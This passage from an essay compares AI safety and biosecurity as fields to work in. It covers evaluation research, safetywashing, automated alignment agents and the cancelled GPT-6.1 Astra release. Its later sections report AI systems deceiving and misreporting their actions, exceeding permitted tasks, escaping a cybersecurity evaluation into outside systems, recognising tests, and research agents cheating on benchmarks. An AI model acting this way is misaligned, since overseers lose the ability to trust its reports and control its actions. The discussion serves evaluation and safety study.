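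Nobody has a strong commercial reason to pay for those trials. If one manufacturer proved that far-UVC worked, its competitors could use the result to sell their own lamps. Companies can already sell lamps without a drug-style approval process, so they don't need the trials to enter the market, but hospitals and public agencies have no regulator's assessment to rely on. Pandora Report's *Lighting The Way* (2025) also identifies unresolved scientific, regulatory and logistical problems.

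Far-UVC trials are more attractive to a donor than the weak evidence for the technology might suggest, because a good trial could help thousands of institutions decide whether to install lamps, and companies are unlikely to fund one. Donors have less reason to pay for millions of lamps now. People who favour physical defences also disagree about whether lamps or air filters are better value. One commenter on *Contra Binder on far-UVC and filtration* calculated that a single lamp would cost 9 to 46 times the monthly minimum wage in Nigeria.

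Even a successful care-home trial would not show how much the lamps could slow a pandemic. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, stopping the outbreak's growth requires preventing two-thirds of infections. If half of infections happened in buildings with lamps, and the lamps prevented 90% of those, each person would still infect an average of 1.65 others and the outbreak would keep growing. If 80% happened in buildings with lamps, each person would infect an average of 0.84 others and the outbreak would shrink. Reaching 80% would probably require lamps in many homes as well as in offices and schools.

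Someone would also have to maintain the lamps and keep them switched on, although passive devices take less effort than masks. The Danish researchers found a few of their lamps unplugged during a six-month trial that they were monitoring. Air purifiers have a similar weakness. According to CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*, they can, but "only if they're used properly".

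### Why physical barriers appeal, and what they leave open

The best argument for both technologies is that physical barriers don't require identifying the pathogen. Soviet scientists tried to combine smallpox with Ebola and bred plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics, and most lists of threats would have left out mirror bacteria. A filter can catch any of these regardless of their genes.

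Snyder-Beattie thinks the lungs need the most protection because they have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes and people can't stop breathing. Skin is a good barrier, goggles are easy to improvise, and people can sterilise food, water and surfaces. Rich countries have largely controlled waterborne disease but still suffer respiratory pandemics. He also argues that enough ultraviolet energy will break something in any very small organism, whether or not its DNA resembles that of known life.

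This is good evidence that physical defences can cover threats that vaccines might miss. It doesn't establish how large a protection factor people will need, or whether they will get it. Mirror bacteria could blow in from soil and plants, with no mask to filter them at the source, so a worker would have only the protection factor of 100 from their own mask. Some elastomeric respirators achieve more than 1,000, and people might add a second layer of clean air using a filter and a vacuum cleaner motor. These measures would not save infected crops.

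Protection is also weaker in real buildings than in studies. In studies from the 1940s, glycol vapour, a chemical mist used in theatre fog machines, killed enough airborne microbes to cut their concentration by a factor of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie calls that close to a best case and expects a factor of only about 30 in practice, because outside air keeps carrying new microbes in and the vapour out.

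Protecting workers with a stockpile involves more steps that can fail. Suppose 90% of a water company's staff receive their masks in time, 90% of those get a good seal, 80% of those wear them carefully enough, and 80% of those are willing to come to work. Only about 52% of the workforce would be protected and present. If the company needed 60% to keep running, it would fail even if every filter worked. If 95% rather than 80% were willing to come to work, it would have nearly 62% and could keep running.

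Companies can rehearse parts of this now. They could send out masks without warning, test the seals, and ask a shift to run a plant in them for several days. Such drills would reveal missing addresses, poor fits and jobs that are impossible when workers can't hear each other clearly. A donor deciding how to spend the next million dollars would learn more from these drills than from another laboratory test of the filters.

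Snyder-Beattie replies that people will wear masks properly if infection means death, which a drill can't test. He is probably right about many of those who go to work, provided they know the danger. They might not know in time if the disease took weeks to cause symptoms, which is one reason his plan also needs early detection. Fear could also keep staff at home. The estimate of how many would come to work has to rest on judgement, because no trial can expose people to a lethal pandemic.

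## Evidence on whether AI safety work can be measured and agreed on

Nobody can stage an AI takeover or a lethal pandemic as a test. Two further complaints about AI safety are that its researchers have no agreed solution and that they can't measure their progress. Either would make the field less tractable. Without some agreement, a new researcher could spend years on work that most colleagues consider useless, and nobody would find out who was right if progress couldn't be measured.

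### What specialists agree on

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It concludes that technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations. For example, users now find it harder to get harmful answers from a model, but can sometimes still get them by rewording the request. Developers can make a system more robust by using several safeguards at once, much as people combine vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection.

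Layered safeguards help less if they share a weakness. Suppose each of three safeguards stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if 5% of attacks exploit a flaw all three share, about 50 in a thousand get through.

Bengio and colleagues also write that researchers still understand little about how models work internally, and that current techniques can't make AI systems reliable enough for many high-stakes uses. So the complaint that AI safety has no agreed solution is right. But people who disagree about how to solve a problem can still agree on what to do next, just as doctors who disagree about a diagnosis may all order the same scan.

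A survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives some evidence of this. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people did so. They used a five-point scale to say how far they agreed with two statements about each area:

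- **Importance:** solving its main challenges would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The second statement is about a fixed sum rather than a percentage increase in resources, so it combines two factors from the three-factor formula, tractability and neglectedness.

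The table shows some of the areas with the most and least agreement. The variance would be 0 if everyone gave the same rating, and about 4 if half chose 1 and half chose 5.

| Research area | People rating it | Importance | Tractability | Average variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 16 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 0.29 |
| Better methods of evaluation | 14–15 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 0.45 |
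| Monitoring AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 0.47 |
| Building AI that people can verify | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 2.80 |
| Tracing features and circuits inside models | 6–7 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 2.56 |
| Limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks | 5 | 3.60 | 2.80 | 2.00 |

The specialists mostly agreed on the value of finding out what models can do and monitoring their behavior. They disagreed much more about how to make models safe or understand their inner workings. They also rated some areas as highly important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much in them. For example, eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when it has no incentive to, scored 4.25 for importance but 3.25 for tractability, which is close to neutral.

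Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly recruited people who had published on the listed areas, and people rarely specialise in something they consider unimportant or hopeless. Respondents also chose which areas to rate.

The samples are also tiny. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, forecasting what new abilities larger models will have, and all three gave it the maximum 5. Even if only 60% of all specialists would give it a 5, three chosen at random would all do so about one time in five. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because they had too few ratings to analyse.

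A much larger survey of this kind would still leave two gaps. The survey's threshold for severe harm is far below an existential catastrophe, so a high rating doesn't mean that the work would reduce existential risk. The survey also left out governance, although Cotra found straightforward work especially scarce outside technical research.

AI safety specialists can endorse a next step without knowing how much of the risk it would remove, as with DNA synthesis screening. Biosecurity has a fuller published description than AI safety does of what a finished defence might look like, although a small group of people wrote much of it. The most widely endorsed steps in AI safety would mainly produce information, which lowers the risk only if developers know how to fix the problems they find or are willing to stop.

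### Why a good result can mislead

Karnofsky was much less optimistic about measurement before he began praising the field's well-scoped projects. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an older essay on his blog Cold Takes, he warned that people might find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded in reducing the risk from AI. He suggested that AI safety could be "an unusually difficult sort of science".

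A model may behave well because someone is testing it. Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 opportunities to deceive its users and it never does. If the model behaves the same way after release, the developer can be about 95% confident that it will deceive users less than once in every 3,000 opportunities. But if the model can tell that it is being tested, the result may be very weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

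A test like this can still be useful, especially when a model fails it. Suppose 30% of new models would seriously deceive their users, and a test catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. A model that passes has about a 9% chance of being deceptive. Now suppose half of the deceptive models that the test would have caught recognise the test and behave well. A model that passes then has a 22% chance of being deceptive, not much better than the initial 30%. Failing is still fairly strong evidence of deception, because 63% of the models that fail are deceptive, compared with 77% before.

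Results on weaker models may also not carry over to stronger ones. If a model can't plan an elaborate deception, developers can't use it to test whether their methods would prevent one. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems weren't capable enough to escape human control and leave people no clear way to regain it. This meant that nobody had tested a safeguard on a system that could escape this way.

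Some models have since come closer to the behaviour that worries researchers. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes how OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity evaluation while trying to complete their assignment and eventually got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents like this give researchers real cases to study, but they are a damaging way to learn that the containment was inadequate.

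*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5–20 percentage points between test formats, and that researchers can't predict the size of the difference from one format alone. If a new training method improves a multiple-choice score by 10 points, a change of format might make just as large a difference. Tests that send questions straight to a model can also misrepresent its safety as an agent, when other software lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

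### Safety scores that follow capability

A model's safety score can also rise simply because the model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how often this happens. It gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to best capture the differences between the models. It also ranked the models on various safety benchmarks and calculated how closely each ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% would mean that the models came in the same order on safety as on capability.

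| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when people can provide little supervision | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| How well answers match human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks that people wrote | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

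For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams correlate at about 81.5%. The first two benchmarks therefore measured something very close to general ability. On the last two, more capable models tended to do worse, so a developer couldn't improve the score just by building a bigger model.

This affects the marginal value of safety research. Suppose a company's old model scored 60 on a safety benchmark and its new one scores 80, but greater capability alone would have raised the score to 78. Safety research then accounts for only 2 of the 20 points. The other 18 may reflect a real improvement, but users would have got it without safety research.

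Ren and colleagues recommended that people who publish safety benchmarks report how closely each one correlates with capability. They warned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, and that a high correlation doesn't prove a particular safety method is useless, because researchers can test the same model before and after applying the method. They doubted that the field would keep to this more careful comparison, since researchers had drifted away from similar rules in the past. The paper's results show that some popular safety measures were poor and give researchers a way to detect poor ones.

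### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) compared models before and after training. The researchers gave AI agents ten problems to reduce, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (abandoning the truth to agree with a user). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic.

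For each problem, four agents surveyed earlier research. Five more agents then spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to train a small open model, sharing their results as they went. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one powerful chip. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

The agents tried to improve the small model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method closed, then combined the results using a geometric mean. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third therefore scores zero, even though its ordinary average would be 33%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

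Chen and colleagues checked in several ways that the improvements were real. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark for each problem entirely secret from them. On all ten problems, the model trained with the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, the trained models did better on almost every problem.

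When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise. This is a good reason to distrust any safety claim that relies on one score.

In two experiments on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score, a partial improvement that fits the word "mitigate" in the study's title. The main target models were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which companies use to make their models more capable.

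They also compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the agents could try a method, see the score and try again, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors above the true value by chance. And on three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved the safety score and preserved the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. In a separate experiment, agents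 that started from a human idea did about as well as agents that chose their own.

The costs may matter more than whether the agents or the people won. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would therefore cost about $960, not counting the chips, compared with $1,200 for one person working for eight hours. If agents can do this work so cheaply, well-specified, measurable tasks become a weaker reason for another person to join AI safety. People would add more by designing the benchmarks and working on problems that nobody yet knows how to measure. Biosecurity work such as delivering respirators is much harder to hand over to a language model.

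Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model help align a stronger one, an arrangement that future developers may need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the model's Petri score, so the audit was no longer an independent check. The stronger model was also only slightly more capable, scoring 158 on a general index compared with 156 for the weaker one.

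Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious cases, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitoring caught. They warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could do more damage to the results.

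The study's greatest limitation is that every problem in it already had a good test. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures may have no benchmark for agents to work on, and that others may appear only during tasks lasting several days, which would make each experiment much slower. Alignment research could then fall behind capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI sabotages it. Alignment includes many vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. AI agents could make systematic mistakes on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice, and produce a convincing but false argument that the next model is safe. Developers who believed this argument would go ahead with the model, when they might have hesitated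 had they known they had no solution.

The August study only partly supports Karnofsky's hope that AI systems could do millions of person-years of alignment research within months. They may soon do much of the work on problems whose answers can be checked. If the remaining danger comes from problems whose answers can't be, doing the checkable work faster won't help much.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

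In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a new model because of its own safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always accurately describe what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without asking. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

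The model had improved in another way by becoming less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* gives much the same account. All these articles draw on a *Wall Street Journal* report that quoted Jain, so they don't independently confirm one another.

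The episode is evidence that measurement can work and that alignment can fail. OpenAI tested a new model, found that it behaved worse than an older one, and changed its plans. The company had strong commercial reasons to release the model, which makes its unfavourable finding more believable. But OpenAI's training had produced a model that was better at completing difficult tasks and worse at respecting limits. The company had detected the problem but still had to investigate its cause, according to Digital Trends.

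This fits the expert survey, where specialists agreed much more about how to look for dangerous behaviour than about how to prevent it. Agents had reduced deception only weeks earlier in the August study, but they did so in a model with about 2 billion parameters, using benchmarks for one particular kind of lie. That improvement needn't carry over to the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own actions during long tasks.

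The episode is weaker evidence of how reliable the tests are. They caught a model that misbehaved while OpenAI was watching, but they might not catch one that behaved well until release. Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI had already released, more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

Outsiders also have no standard way to check where a company sets its threshold. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision before release that a risk is acceptable. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". A competitor with the same results might have used a lower bar, and OpenAI could lower its own.

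Another incident that month shows that detection and response can fail separately. On 20 September, an agent in training that OpenAI meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. As with early warnings from sewage monitoring, the alert's value depended on how quickly people acted on it. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models while it improved its precautions.

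### Masks, screening and models

Biosecurity and AI safety both measure proxies, but a respirator doesn't behave differently when someone tests it, whereas an AI model might. A filter that stops 99% of particles in a laboratory will stop about the same share of similar particles in a power station. Better laboratory methods can't give AI safety this advantage.

The advantage is smaller for a whole biosecurity programme, because workers may behave differently in a drill than in a pandemic.

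DNA synthesis screening is a closer comparison for AI monitoring, since both have to catch a person or system that may be trying to avoid detection. Auditors of DNA companies can pose as ordinary customers, and nothing would lead the screening software to treat their orders differently from an attacker's. An AI developer can try to make a test look like real work, but the model being tested is itself the source of the danger and might recognise the test.

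As in the earlier example of counting masks, doubt about a project's output should have little effect on someone's choice if the output's effect on risk is much less certain. Suppose an AI safety team knows how much its method really improves a model's behaviour to within a factor of 3, but knows the effect of that improvement on risk only to within a factor of 100. The combined uncertainty is a factor of about 114, nearly all of it from the link to risk rather than from the unreliable test.

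This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent, which may favour AI safety too much. More capable models could do more harm and may also be better at recognising tests, so measurements could be least reliable for the models that pose the greatest risk.

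## Whether the work could do harm

The break-even figures so far assume that a project either lowers the risk or achieves nothing, but some projects might raise it. Sign uncertainty is doubt about whether a project does good or harm on balance.

Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 40% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. On average it does 0.2 units of good, a fifth as much as a project certain to do 1 unit. If the project risked achieving nothing instead of doing harm, the average would be 0.6 units.

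Luke Muehlhauser, who oversees AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, gave a similar example in late 2020, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, and otherwise no effect, costs $25,000 per expected unit of good. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the cost per expected unit of net good doubles to $50,000. A funder who makes risky grants can therefore accept many projects that achieve nothing, but fewer that do harm.

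Ajeya Cotra gave this kind of doubt as a further reason to switch to biosecurity, for people who find it hard to feel good about whether their AI work is "actually important and net positive". She didn't claim that AI work does harm on average, but the doubt alone could be enough to favor biosecurity. Suppose projects in both fields have effects of the same size, but biosecurity projects help nine times in ten and AI safety projects six times in ten, and the rest do equal harm. The average biosecurity project is then worth 0.8 units and the average AI safety project 0.2, a fourfold advantage that is well above the 1.8 biosecurity needs at the middle estimates. If AI safety projects helped three times in four, the advantage would be 1.6, which is just too small. This adjustment would count harm twice if the estimate of tractability already allows for it.

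### How AI safety work could backfire

Safety research can speed up AI development. Ren and colleagues found that some benchmarks track general ability, so researchers who try to raise scores on them may make models more capable. Muehlhauser (2023) warned in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that government funding for alignment research could widen the gap between AI capabilities and the methods for controlling them if officials specified the research poorly.

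People who join an AI company to make it safer also strengthen the company. Critics of Anthropic worry that its efforts to stay at the frontier encourage a race, which could cancel out much or all of the good its research does. Karnofsky, who works there and whose family has a large stake in it, told 80,000 Hours that he thinks many AI companies don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He says the critics wrongly assume that every company would like to slow down but is afraid of losing. He expects Anthropic's competitors would be delighted if it dropped out.

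He accepts that safety-minded people speed up AI to some extent. He thinks progress would slow slightly if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies. He would welcome the delay itself, but thinks the harm from losing those people would outweigh its benefit. Nobody has measured how long the delay would be.

Alignment research could also backfire in ways unrelated to speed. Karnofsky suggested that a promising method might draw people away from a better one and then fail. It might work but convince people that they had solved more of the problem than they had. Or it might give a small group such reliable control over powerful AI that they could seize power. Wiblin suggested that even protecting models from sabotage might have a drawback, since some researchers hope that fear of sabotage will discourage the United States and China from racing. Karnofsky replied that countries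 might race anyway, because they would expect their rivals to take the same risk.

AI policy is harder still, because measures against one danger can make another worse. People worried about misaligned AI usually want a few tightly controlled projects, while people worried about a human power grab want many groups to have access to AI. Most policies move the world toward one of these outcomes, and Karnofsky thinks their chance of doing harm approaches 50%.

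Judgements about harm can easily change. In 2022 Muehlhauser weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research, but by April 2023 he weakly expected them to do net harm, partly because they might bring advanced AI sooner. He said more analysis could change his mind again. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, also found that some proposals look great until someone traces their effects through possible scenarios, though he made an exception for two recommendations.

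### How likely it is to backfire

Wiblin suggested that some technical work, such as alignment and security research, might now have 60/40 odds of helping rather than hurting, judged 20 to 50 years later. He thought most of it would probably make no difference. Karnofsky considered 60/40 more reasonable for that limited goal, but he thought the odds were worse than 51/49 for people who want to improve the next several billion years. Even at 51/49, a project is worth only 2% as much as one of the same size that is certain to help.

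Karnofsky has similar doubts about bed nets. He thinks their odds of doing good are also very close to 50/50 if people judge them by their effects on all future generations. The same doubt applies to a respirator stockpile, because nobody knows what the descendants of the people it saved would do. If this doubt reduces the value of AI safety and biosecurity by the same proportion, it doesn't affect the choice between them.

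Doubts about whether the work could do harm can favour biosecurity over AI safety only if they are specific to AI. One such doubt, raised by Karnofsky, is that for almost any goal in AI, some coalition wants the exact opposite. In global health, nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. Biosecurity is similar, since hardly anyone wants a pandemic, although people disagree about how to prevent one.

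Wiblin objected that doubling all AI safety work would surely be more than 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed, because the good and bad luck of individual projects would tend to even out. Suppose each project independently has a 51% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 49% chance of doing 1 unit of harm. A thousand projects have about a 73% chance of doing more good than harm, and ten thousand have about a 98% chance. We can therefore be more confident about the overall effect of a larger field, but each additional project is still worth only 0.02 units on average. That confidence is misplaced if many projects share a mistaken assumption.

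Despite all this, Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important field to work in and the one with the highest return, though not by orders of magnitude, mainly because it's uncertain whether the work will do good or harm. He also wouldn't give up an incredible opportunity in global poverty or farm animal welfare to do mediocre AI work he disliked. Wiblin had asked him about those fields rather than biosecurity, so this wasn't an endorsement of Cotra's advice. But if AI's lead is that modest, a difference in tractability or personal fit could outweigh it.

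### Muehlhauser's remark

According to a commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Muehlhauser said that almost all the AI governance interventions he looked into were as likely to do harm as good.

Muehlhauser's own words were slightly milder. In a 2021 online discussion about motivated reasoning in effective altruism, he responded to the complaint that cost-effectiveness estimates always seem to come out positive. He wrote that whenever he investigated an "AI-related intervention", he concluded that it was "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive". He was judging these interventions by their effects on the long-run future, as Karnofsky did when he gave odds of 51/49 or worse. The remark wasn't explicitly limited to governance, although Muehlhauser had written in 2020 that he encountered uncertainty about whether work would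 help or harm more often in governance than in technical alignment.

His 2020 post for Open Philanthropy gives the example of tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce the risk of catastrophe or might increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. A well-specified campaign for such a law could therefore succeed and still make the world more dangerous.

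Muehlhauser was unsure whether concrete interventions would help or do harm, so he mostly funded "meta" work, such as research into which goals were worth pursuing and training for people who might pursue them. Training people doesn't remove the uncertainty, though, because they will eventually have to choose policies of their own. Cotra saw the same uncertainty as a reason to consider a different field.

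He has partly revised his view. In April 2023 he wrote that much had changed, and listed 12 US policies that he tentatively thought would reduce existential risk from AI. They included licences for developing the most advanced models, security and testing requirements, and a means of shutting down large computing clusters quickly. He still warned that each policy could do net harm. At the time, he was an unpaid member of Anthropic's board and owned no shares in the company.

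In a later comment, posted as lukeprog, he credited dozens of people with concrete progress on AI risk over years of mostly behind-the-scenes work. His examples, which he qualified with "arguably", included government AI safety institutes, companies' safety policies and export controls on chips. He didn't withdraw the 2021 remark in either place, but he evidently no longer considered every option close to a coin toss.

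### A virus-hunting programme

Biosecurity projects can do harm too, even when they are well specified. In October 2021 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million programme to find unknown animal viruses that might infect people. Its task was clear and its output was easy to count. It aimed to collect about 480,000 samples from wildlife in five years and identify as many as 12,000 new viruses, according to HCN's *USAID Terminates DEEP VZN Program Amid Safety Concerns and Bipartisan Criticism*. That comes to about $260 per sample, or $10,400 per virus if it found all 12,000.

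Critics feared that the programme could start a pandemic by accident, for example if someone caught a virus while collecting or studying it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also worried about deliberate misuse. *The pandemic threat of DEEP VZN* explains that he thought the programme would publish information that could help people cause a pandemic. Better laboratory precautions would not have solved that problem. Opponents considered the search just as likely to start an outbreak as to prevent one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US halts virus hunting research program amid concerns over outbreak risks*. Muehlhauser had reached a similar conclusion about AI projects.

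Two White House biosecurity officials, Jason Matheny and Daniel Gastfriend, privately advised the head of USAID to close DEEP VZN in December 2021, according to BMJ Group. She promised a review. In July 2023 the agency told Senate aides it was shutting the programme down, and later said the decision reflected "the relative risks and impact of our programming". The programme had received about 10% of its funding and had not yet begun field work (Fronteras Desk's *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled*). USAID also said that searching for unknown viruses before they reached humans was not a priority at the time, DT Next reported.

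The cancellation doesn't prove that virus hunting does more harm than good. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Virus Field Research* (2024) that such research had helped people respond to outbreaks and had some predictive value, but that its benefits for prevention were difficult to establish. In January 2026, GAO published a separate report on high-risk pathogen research. According to CIDRAP's *GAO calls for greater transparency on high-risk pathogen research*, the report found that this research had improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and animals, but that experts disagreed about its practical benefits.

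DEEP VZN was concrete in that it had a specified task and a measurable output, but it had no established link to lower risk, and experts disagreed about it. If its critics were right, finding all 12,000 viruses would have been worse than finding none. Neither Snyder-Beattie's plan nor Bakerlee's list includes a project like it, and biosecurity specialists helped to stop it. The programme is therefore poor evidence against the projects in that plan or list, but it shows that a project with a clear target can still do harm.

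### Passive defences and what attackers do instead

Masks and air filters only block what reaches them. Someone who studies a filter learns nothing about how to make a pathogen, and an accident at a mask factory can't start an outbreak. If a respirator stockpile fails, it will probably be because the masks stayed in a warehouse or didn't fit, which wastes money but doesn't make a pandemic more likely. Stockpiles could do harm if a government that wants to use a biological weapon protects its own people first, though stockpiles in many countries would reduce that advantage.

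Defences could also lead attackers to choose a different weapon. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues that good defences might deter people from attempting a biological attack because they would expect it to fail. A commenter pointed out that the benefit depends on what those people do instead. The commenter thought the most likely switch, from biological to chemical weapons, would reduce the overall risk, and cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as a group that made this switch.

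The post doesn't treat this as a major concern either. Defences are most likely to deter attackers with few resources, and a pathogen is probably the most dangerous weapon they could use, because it reproduces itself. A chemical weapon can kill many people but can't spread from one city to the next. If deterred attackers switched to weapons like these, deaths from smaller attacks could rise even as existential risk fell.

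An attacker might instead stay with biological weapons and look for a gap in the defences. The commenter had spoken to someone who feared "pandemic Maginot lines", a reference to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Masks and filters leave fewer gaps than a vaccine against one disease, since they work on any airborne pathogen, but they don't protect crops. Such a gap makes the defence less useful, but the defence would make people less safe only if confidence in masks led them to neglect other precautions.

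The safety advantage therefore applies to passive physical defence, not to biosecurity as a whole. Four of Bakerlee's ten projects are in this category: respirator stockpiles, home-made respirators, home-made cleanrooms, and the sensors that check whether they work. Food stockpiles don't block pathogens, but they could reasonably count as a fifth because they are just as hard to misuse.

The other five have less of this advantage. A team that tests safeguards will learn how to get past them and must keep that knowledge from attackers. Demonstrations of AI-assisted biology and more press coverage could draw attention to the wrong ideas. Restrictions on mirror life could obstruct useful research if legislators draft them badly. The effect of recruitment depends on what the recruits go on to do.

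Of the measures in the four pillars plan, protective equipment and protected buildings most clearly favor defenders over attackers. Early detection gives an attacker little help, but a false alarm could do a lot of harm. Developing medical countermeasures can require people to work with dangerous pathogens.

The jobs Cotra suggested were in pathogen detection, stockpiling protective equipment and sterilisation technology, all of which are fairly hard to misuse. Someone who left AI policy because they weren't sure it was doing good would have much less reason for doubt in those jobs. They might have many of the same doubts if they moved to biosecurity policy or public advocacy instead.
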